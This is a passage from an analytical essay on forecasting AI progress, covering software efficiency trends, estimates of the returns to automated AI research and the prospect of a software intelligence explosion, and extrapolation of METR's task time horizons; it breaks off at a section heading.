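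In November 2026, OpenAI published a different series, the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

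The series covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, mostly because of the training that follows pretraining, but this measure shows little of that progress.

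Log-perplexity also doesn't control for computation, so the acceleration in 2026 could come from larger training runs, better software or both. Ord has suggested that the bend in the curve may be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small. If the bend is real, the software trend is much less regular than Moore's law was.

### Inference prices as a second measure

Training efficiency determines how much compute it takes to train a model. The compute needed for inference matters more for the feedback models, because it limits how many AI researchers can run on a fixed stock of chips.

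Companies usually charge for inference by the token. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, the lowest price for a model that matched GPT-3.5 on MMLU fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. This is a drop of more than 280-fold, or a halving about every three months. Epoch AI reported in March 2025 that prices for a fixed level of performance had fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

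These declines are faster than most estimates of gains in training efficiency, but cheaper chips, busier data centres, thinner profit margins and distilled models also lower prices. Hernandez and Brown give an example from a public contest, in which the dollar cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, in less than a year. The number of operations needed for that accuracy had fallen only tenfold, over about four years. When they counted operations for inference instead of dollars, efficiency doubled every 13 to 15 months, close to their figure for training.

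Price per token can also mislead when models use more tokens per answer, as recent models do by writing out long chains of reasoning first. If tokens cost a tenth as much but an answer takes 20 times as many, the answer costs twice as much. The extra reasoning may be worth paying for, but a forecaster should track the price of a finished task.

### Software and chip progress compared

An engineer can check the transistor count of a finished chip, but researchers can't check a decade of gains in training efficiency the same way. Nobody has trained a 2012 network with the computation of 2023, so they have to estimate how well it would have performed.

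Moore's law and training efficiency also use different units. Doubling the number of transistors gives chip designers twice as many to work with, while doubling training efficiency halves the compute needed for a result that someone has already achieved. The closest chip measure is computation per dollar, which has improved by about 30% a year for AI chips. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in software efficiency, that would give a developer with a constant budget nearly four times as much effective compute each year, but the developer's model would not be four times as capable.

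Transistors have also stayed comparable for fifty years, while AI tests last only a few. Measuring a long software trend therefore requires a statistical model that joins several tests together, and the result depends on the method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used different methods on much the same data and estimated that compute needs fall anywhere from sixfold to 20-fold a year. In Moore's-law terms, that is a doubling time of between about three and five months.

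Chip density rose in fairly even steps that the industry scheduled in its roadmap. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, one invention, the transformer, accounts for 72% of the doublings in language-model efficiency up to 2023, and no one can schedule the next such invention. Progress in data looks more like progress in chips, since it came through many rounds of better collection and filtering. A forecast that assumes steady efficiency gains is therefore safer if they come mainly from data than if they depend on another invention like the transformer.

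Software advances can spread much faster than advances in chipmaking. A chip company that learns how a rival's new process works still needs years and billions of dollars to build a factory, whereas an AI company can use a better training method in its next training run. Chan and colleagues add that improved AI systems can be used immediately for AI research. Secrecy slows the spread between companies, though. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its rivals do, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), though he can't see their figures. And when a gain depends on scale, a small laboratory that copies the method gets only part of the benefit.

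The record for language models covers only 11 years, but on the 22,000-fold estimate, their efficiency doubled 14 times in that period. Transistor counts took about 28 years to double as many times. Hernandez and Brown cite a longer record from an older branch of software. On a benchmark of scheduling and planning problems, programs doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, with the hardware held constant. The head of a company that sells such programs compiled the benchmark, so he had a reason to show large gains, but it suggests that software efficiency can keep doubling for decades.

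For language models, nearly all of those 14 doublings came while training computation was growing about fourfold a year. The 2026 Claude models give the first substantial hint of how fast software improves when training runs grow more slowly, but Anthropic has not published the efficiency figures needed to measure that rate.

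## Does AI research return enough to speed itself up?

An AI company that had automated its own research could run better software on the computers it already had, without waiting for a new factory. Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on whether r, the returns to research effort, is above 1 for AI software.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson looked for an answer in past growth rates, in Forethought's March 2025 report on automated AI research. They started with image recognition, where Epoch AI had found that training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The number of researchers grew more slowly, and Epoch AI's central estimate of r was 1.4. In steady growth, an r of 1.4 means that research effort took about 12.6 months to double. Epoch AI had made similar estimates for other kinds of software:

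| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by data needed | 1.6 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Linear programming, used for planning and scheduling | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Eth and Davidson also made a much broader comparison. Across algorithms of all kinds, the median improvement on problems with large datasets was 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by around 7% a year. That gives an r of about 4. They rightly warn against relying on this estimate, since most programmers never try to improve an algorithm.

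They put r for AI at roughly 1 to 4, because training efficiency leaves out new capabilities and improvements made after pretraining. They then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2, because the supply of compute stops growing in their scenario. Both adjustments are educated guesses, and the final range includes 1.

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made newer estimates of r for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting the different authors who had published papers in each field. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for image recognition, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

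Counting authors is a rough method. Language models borrow ideas from image recognition, so a count of language researchers misses some of the people responsible. The true r is higher than the estimate if the number of missing people grew more slowly than the number counted, and lower if it grew faster.

### A tenfold speed-up in seventeen months

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how fast progress could accelerate once AI did all the research. Averaged across the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. They assume that the effective number of AI researchers grows in proportion to software quality, A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39.

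Each doubling of A then multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. For the pace to rise tenfold, A has to double 8.5 times, which they round up to nine. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency:

4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Less than two months later, the equation reaches infinity, so its results near the end can't be taken literally. The timeline also depends heavily on the starting pace. If the first doubling took eight months, as in the older estimate for language models, the same nine doublings would take two and a half years.

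The λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6. Economists usually assume that λ is below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Researchers in a small field might help each other more than they hinder each other, but that would be surprising in a workforce of millions.

When output and effort both grow steadily, their growth rates determine only the ratio of λ to β. Halving both exponents would fit the same growth rates equally well. The table shows how this changes the calculation, along with two cases in which r is 1 or lower. All four cases start from a doubling time of 4.5 months.

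| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Doublings in the first 17 months | Time until the pace is ten times today's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.4 | 76% | 9 | 17 months |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.4 | 87% | 4.8 | 32 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 3.8 | never |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.7 | 123% | 3 | never |

The first two rows have the same r, but the second takes nearly twice as long to reach a tenfold pace. In the last row, each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before, and nine doublings take almost nine years. The last three rows are hard to tell apart in the first year, though, with between 2.3 and 3.1 doublings each.

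### Compute grew along with the researchers

All the estimates of r come from years when compute was growing very fast, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger experiments, or from methods, such as the transformer, that help mainly in large training runs. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make the estimates too high for a company whose compute had stopped growing.

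A simple model gives the size of the overestimate. In it, research effort is L^α × E^(1−α), where L is labour, E is compute for experiments, and α is labour's share. If only labour doubles, effort rises by a factor of 2^α, so the returns to labour alone are α times r. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If α is one-third, and compute grew in step with the number of authors, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6. Even if α is one-half, they become 0.6 to 0.95, which is still below 1.

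The reply is that better software also lets researchers run experiments with less compute. Forethought gives the example of a method that lets researchers train a GPT-3-sized model on a laptop. Every researcher with a laptop could then run experiments that once needed a data centre. If doubling efficiency doubles the number of useful experiments the same computers can run, E grows as fast as L, and the full r applies again.

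This reply works only if experiments of a fixed size stay useful. As companies train larger models, they may need larger experiments to find out what works. An efficiency gain then reduces the compute needed for a given experiment, but the company also uses the gain to train a larger model. That model calls for larger experiments, so the number the company can run stays the same.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested both possibilities in 2025, using changes in the price of labour relative to compute. When they assumed that only the total amount of experimental compute mattered, labour and compute looked like substitutes, so a company could make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. The two looked like strong complements when they assumed that experiments had to grow with the largest training runs, so extra researchers would soon achieve little without extra compute. Chan and colleagues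 conclude that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion in the second case. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Some evidence suggests that small experiments are enough. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But predicting how a known method will scale is easier than finding out which of a hundred new methods will work best at an untried scale. The transformer's advantage over older networks was much smaller in small training runs, so a laboratory limited to those runs might have undervalued it.

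Complementary inputs don't rule out a large speed-up. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a standard formula for combining two inputs, in which a number ρ sets how well one can replace the other. With equal weights, the formula is:

effort = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, the first term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with E fixed at 1, effort can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ). At a ρ of −0.2, the value considered in the essay, unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress about 30-fold, enough to fit a year of progress into 12 days. The limit is fourfold at −0.5 and only twofold at −1. Nobody has measured ρ well enough to choose between these values.

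### Tasks that resist automation, and work that has to happen in order

If people still have to do 5% of research work at their usual speed, research can go at most 20 times as fast, however good the AI gets.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that automating 13% of tasks across the economy could be enough for explosive growth. They include feedback through chips and investment as well as software, and they assume that human tasks never become a bottleneck. In a model with bottlenecks, each additional AI worker adds less than the one before, and the acceleration fades. Davidson and colleagues show that automation can still overcome the bottlenecks if it keeps spreading to new tasks fast enough. How fast it will spread is an empirical question, and nobody has data on which research tasks will take longest to automate.

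Bottlenecks can also arise inside the software. Cunningham and colleagues describe a training process with two necessary parts, where total compute is the sum of what each part uses. If the parts use equal amounts and AI improves only one of them, total efficiency can at most double, even if that part no longer needs any compute. Some parts also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts" that stop when AI has used up the easy gains in one area.

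Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) is more optimistic about the remaining human work. It argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Anthropic's models now do well. By its account, choosing directions is a single-digit percentage of the work, so people who did nothing else could each steer far more research. This is a good argument for a large speed-up but a weaker one for a speed-up that keeps going, because the people choosing directions don't get faster.

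Research also can't be divided among an unlimited number of workers. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer has enough compute to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands it employs, assuming expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than current models. A thousandfold increase in L would cut the doubling time of software from 4.5 months to 12 minutes with λ at 1.40, or to about a day with λ at 0.7. But training a single frontier model can take three months or more.

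The equation gives such results because economists developed it for growth of a few per cent a year. Philip Trammell's *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026), which Chan and colleagues cite, addresses this by limiting how much progress extra researchers can add at a given level of technology. The limit reflects the fact that some results have to come before others. For example, adding researchers doesn't help analyse an experiment that is still running.

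AI researchers could be faster thinkers as well as more numerous, which helps with problems that have to be solved in sequence. Faster thinking doesn't shorten a training run, but Forethought suggests that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to do so. For example, after a 30-fold gain, a company could finish its next training run in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. It could also keep improving one model after pretraining instead of starting again. Unless such methods can keep shortening the cycle without limit, Ord's point about generation time applies to software too, and growth stays finite at every date.

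### How much depends on the initial jump

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) tries to take account of most of these objections at once. Its central estimate of r starts with image recognition and then changes five times:

| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training makes models more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
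| Developers also improve models after pretraining | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for methods that suit ever-larger training runs | 1.7 |
| Returns fall by 2030 as software gets closer to its limits | 1.2 |

The result is close to the starting point only because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. Changing any one of them by a third could move r close to 1 or past it. Forethought's range for r, 0.4 to 3.6, reflects this sensitivity.

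Forethought's model also includes duplicated work, with λ at 0.6, and gives labour a share of one-half. With those values and the central r of 1.2, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the one before, so the feedback loop barely accelerates. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, each doubling takes 76% as long. The two calculations differ far more in λ and the treatment of compute than in r.

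Most of the speed comes from the sudden increase in labour when a company first automates its research. Forethought assumes that the company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and that software progress then becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. At a steady eight times the recent pace, one year would bring eight years' worth of software progress. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so those eight years equal four years of AI progress overall.

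This explains why the model can give a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in one year, even though r is so close to 1. It gives about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in one year. Progress that fast requires returns to stay high and software to be far from its limits. Forethought estimates that those limits are between 6 and 16 factors of ten away.

There is even less evidence for the initial jump than for r. One source is a survey of five researchers, whose estimates for AI progress overall ranged from twofold to 20-fold. The jump may also be spread over several years, because AI systems that can do only part of the research will arrive first and find many of the easy improvements. Forethought describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and doesn't put much faith in the specific numbers.

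### Why an r of 5 for chips doesn't carry over

Chip research had an r of about 5, and Forethought cites estimates of 5 to 7 for other measures of computing hardware. These figures are well above the estimates for AI, but they measure returns to hardware research, so they aren't direct evidence that r for AI is above 1.

The chip figure includes equipment as well as researchers, while an automated AI company with a fixed stock of computers would increase only its labour. If labour makes up half of research effort in both fields, r is about 2.6 for chips but only 0.6 to 0.95 for AI.

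Chips also never did the work of chip researchers. Better chips gave engineers better tools, but a chip with twice as many transistors did not do the work of twice as many engineers. Bloom and colleagues could therefore measure r without estimating how much research a better chip contributes. For AI, the feedback loop depends both on how much research improves AI and on how much the improved AI contributes to research.

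If running a model takes half as much compute, a company can run twice as many copies, so the gain in workforce is easy to calculate. But the estimates of r use training efficiency, which lets a company train a more capable model with the same compute, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more capable one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective workforce grows in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable. In its August 2025 model, Forethought assumes that one doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of the workforce, which is the step from 1.4 to 2.8 in the table above. The choice between these assumptions matters as much as most of the disputes about r itself.

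### The measurements that would decide it

Cunningham and colleagues avoid counting AI researchers and try to measure this missing step directly. In their model, AI progress can accelerate without any growth in staff or compute if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- r, the returns to research effort
- the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point of AI capability
- the points of capability gained from higher training efficiency

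The calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, to measure capability. It sets r to 1 because training efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. A doubling of training efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which makes the third number about 6.5. The second number therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, meaning that one extra point of capability has to make research about 15% more productive.

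They then estimate how much each point raises productivity now. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, the gain per point is just over 4%.

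The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which training efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the other figures unchanged, r becomes 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, below the 9% they calculated. So the calculation can't establish that AI progress is safely short of self-sustaining acceleration. In a note for METR, two of the researchers call the calibration very loose and write that they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

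AI companies already have much of the missing data. The most useful figures would be how fast training efficiency grows in their own models and how they split research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. With these figures, outsiders could estimate r without counting authors.

A company could also measure how far labour can replace compute by giving research teams random amounts of each. This would be expensive with human staff but cheaper with AI agents. The cheapest option Cunningham and colleagues suggest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If most expected little from extra researchers alone, the case for a software-driven intelligence explosion would be much weaker.

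### What AI companies have observed so far

AI already does a large share of the work at the companies that build it. According to Anthropic, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate of the gain was fourfold, which Anthropic also expects to be somewhat high.

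The models do best when someone else has set the goal and a program can score the result. Anthropic regularly asks them to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Anthropic also gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, which was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

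Judgement is improving more slowly, or at least is harder to measure. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice and asked its models what they would have done next. Its best model of November 2025 improved on the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and its best of April 2026 did so 64%. Because Anthropic picked only poor choices, the results don't show that the models have better judgement than researchers in general.

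More recent figures support this. Chan and colleagues report that AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development with only broad human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A company probably wouldn't devote that much compute to the models unless they were useful. However, OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

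The length of tasks that models can reliably complete without help is a rough guide to the pace of AI progress, which none of these figures measures. Anthropic estimates that this length now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months before, a rate 1.75 times as fast.

AI's help with research could explain a change of that size. If labour makes up half of research effort, researchers who get four times as much done will double the rate of progress. But growing budgets for staff and compute could explain it too. Even if the speed-up came entirely from AI, it could be a one-time gain, like that from any good tool, which wouldn't require r to be above 1.

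Anthropic wrote in June that it did not yet have an AI system that could design and develop its own successor without people, and that such a system was not inevitable. In September, Chan and colleagues, citing Cunningham and colleagues, judged that productivity gains from AI were still too small to set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

The pace of AI progress alone can't show whether AI research is speeding itself up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple model to show that progress can be fast without speeding itself up, and that it can start to do so before anyone sees the acceleration. The clearest evidence would be a pace that kept rising while a company's staff and compute stayed the same. But according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, staff at the leading companies has been growing two-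 to threefold a year, and the world's supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold a year.

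## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete

Many forecasters extrapolate a trend in what AI models can do, without considering the returns to research. They usually use the time horizon, which is the length of tasks that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, when METR introduced the measure, and up to 27 hours by November 2026.

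A task's length in hours describes how hard it is for people, and a model may need far less time. AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks the agents complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### How METR measures a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, take a person a few seconds. One of the hardest, making a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times as fast, takes eight hours.

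Professionals with an average of five years' experience then made timed attempts at most of the tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated each task by the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a rating of two hours. They had to estimate the times for 21 tasks themselves.

Each model tried each task about eight times, and a program scored the results. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

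success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, h is the model's time horizon, meaning the task length at which its success rate is 50%, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a time horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86, the curve gives 80% success on 24-minute tasks and 20% on ten-hour tasks.

The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's success rate on individual tasks near its horizon can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

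### From seven months to 3.6

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon for the leading models from GPT-2 to early 2025, and found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days). They also noticed that recent models had been improving faster.

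Later estimates confirmed this. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time for 2025 at around 135 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) added harder ones in November 2026.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time |
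|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days |
| Kwa and colleagues | 2024 | 143 days |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2025, to August | 135 days |
| METR, original tasks | Since 2024 | 109 days |
| METR, *Time Horizon 1.1* | Since 2024 | 89 days |
| Kinniment and colleagues | Recent models, as of November 2026 | 3.6 months (about 110 days) |

The doubling times of 109 and 89 days cover the same period. When METR changed the tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. So the rise from 89 days to 110 between January and November isn't good evidence of a slowdown.

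The end points don't establish the doubling rate either. Going from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months takes 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, but METR measured the two values on different sets of tasks.

### From 27 hours to a working month

Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work, about 167 hours, as a milestone, partly because new employees start to become useful after about that long. Going from 27 hours to 167 is a 6.2-fold increase, or 2.6 doublings. AI would reach the milestone in about nine months, in September 2027, if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or in about 18 months, around June 2028, if each takes seven.

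The table adds three harder targets.

| Target | Doublings from 27 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month of work, 50% success | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| A month of work, 80% success | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months |
| A month of work for someone who knows the project | 6.0 | 21 months | 42 months |
| A year of work (2,000 hours), 50% success | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |

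The second row assumes that a model's 80% time horizon is still about a fifth of its 50% time horizon, as it was in 2025. The third row draws on a small test with METR's own software, in which outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. METR rates tasks by how long they take a newcomer, so the row assumes that a newcomer needs ten months to do what an insider does in one. Ten is probably too high for a long project, because a newcomer learns along the way.

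The slower rate delays the first forecast by nine months and the last by 21. A stricter target matters just as much, since AI would take about as long to reach month-long tasks with 80% success at the fast rate as with 50% success at the slow rate.

The seven-month doubling trend has already underestimated progress once. Extrapolated from a task length of one hour in March 2025, it gives about seven hours for November 2026, a quarter of what METR found.

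Forecasters who adjusted the trend for recent news have a mixed record too. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of just over two hours. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed 24 hours for the end of the year, slightly above the long-run trend. Seven weeks later, after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) called that guess much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and expected more than 100 hours. METR's figure is now 27 hours, so her first guess looks better than her correction, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

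*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error used a sizeable share of companies' computing power. A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, so growth had not slowed by November.

### How well technology trends have predicted the future

Other technologies have much longer records on which to test forecasting rules. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Under Moore's law, applied to costs in general, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared these and several other rules on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law and Moore's law forecast almost equally well.

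Wright's law and Moore's law tie because they make the same forecasts when cumulative production grows at a steady exponential rate. If cumulative production of solar panels doubles every two years and each doubling cuts their cost by 20%, the cost also falls by 20% every two years, so both laws fit the record perfectly. Their forecasts differ only if the growth rate changes. If production starts doubling every four years, Wright's law predicts a 20% fall every four years, while Moore's law still predicts one every two. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's, and that when one forecast too high or too low, the other usually did the same.

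The time-horizon record has the same weakness, since spending, staff and computing power all grew quickly over the period METR measured. Kwa and colleagues warn that the trend could slow if computing power grows more slowly, though better algorithms could partly compensate. Researchers at METR have also studied how slower growth in training compute might slow progress.

As a rough calculation, suppose compute and software each contribute half of the growth in time horizons, which is how Forethought divides recent AI progress. If compute grew half as fast, the doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to 4.8, and reaching a one-month time horizon would take about 13 months instead of nine. If compute stopped growing, the doubling time would be 7.2 months and the wait 19 months. The wait would be longer still if a lack of compute for experiments also slowed software progress.

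Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how large the errors in such forecasts should be. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant plus a random shock. A shock is permanent, so after a bad year the cost doesn't return to the old line but continues from its new level. A forecaster takes the average of the last m yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead. The expected squared error, measured in units of the usual yearly shock, is:

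(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ on its own comes from future shocks, which add up however well the forecaster knows the trend. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the trend's slope, so it shrinks with a longer record but grows with the square of the forecast's length. The factor in front reflects uncertainty about the size of the shocks. Taking square roots gives the typical error as a multiple of one year's shock:

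| Length of record | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| 20 years | 1.1 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 40 years | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

In Farmer and Lafond's data, the price of a transistor fell by about 39% a year, and the yearly change in the logarithm of the price typically differed from its average by 0.24. A five-year forecast based on 38 years of data should typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.8, and one based on only five years of data by a factor of 2.9. The price falls twelvefold over the same five years, so even the worse forecast is useful.

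Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies by making more than 6,000 forecasts from past dates, as if later data were unknown. The formula worked well once they allowed for good and bad years tending to come in runs, which makes errors somewhat larger. Some trends broke during the period studied, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. Their results are encouraging for people who extrapolate, but apply only to technologies that turned out to improve. People who forecast AI from time horizons have made a similar selection, because they chose a measure that was already climbing.

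It would be a mistake to use the formula to calculate an error bar for time horizons. Farmer and Lafond studied costs, and their fastest-improving technology was DNA sequencing, whose cost halved about every ten months. Time horizons double much faster than that. Farmer and Lafond also found that faster trends tend to be noisier, but nobody knows whether that relationship holds at such speeds.

The general lesson carries over. In the formula, the two sources of error are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record reaches back. The fast trend in time horizons goes back only to about 2024, so a forecast for September 2027 reaches ahead by less than a third of the record's length. A forecast for a year-long time horizon reaches ahead by about two-thirds of that length, so errors in the slope matter much more.

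A forecaster in March 2025 who used all the data since 2019 did worse than one who used only the models of 2024. A longer record normally helps, but this one mixes two different rates. Nobody could have been sure in advance which forecast would do better, since seven models are very few to base a new trend on.

### Too few long tasks

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra counted 19 METR software tasks longer than eight hours, 14 of which the model solved at least once. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

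The harder tasks in the November update extend the range, but the problem will return. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. For month-long tasks, the same plan would take 16,700 hours and cost over five million dollars. Time is a harder constraint than money, because measuring how long a year-long task takes a person requires a year, and at the current rate time horizons grow tenfold in that time.

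Consistent errors in the human times shift the time horizons but have little effect on the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with the uncertainty in those times included. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people moved every time horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, the trend line moves up but keeps its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would shift the date of a one-month time horizon by about four months at the fast rate. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check.

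A related objection is that multiplying human time by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the earlier growth was therefore easier to achieve than it looked. But outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, and all the growth since March 2025 has been above 30 minutes.

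### Tidy tasks and coin-toss reliability

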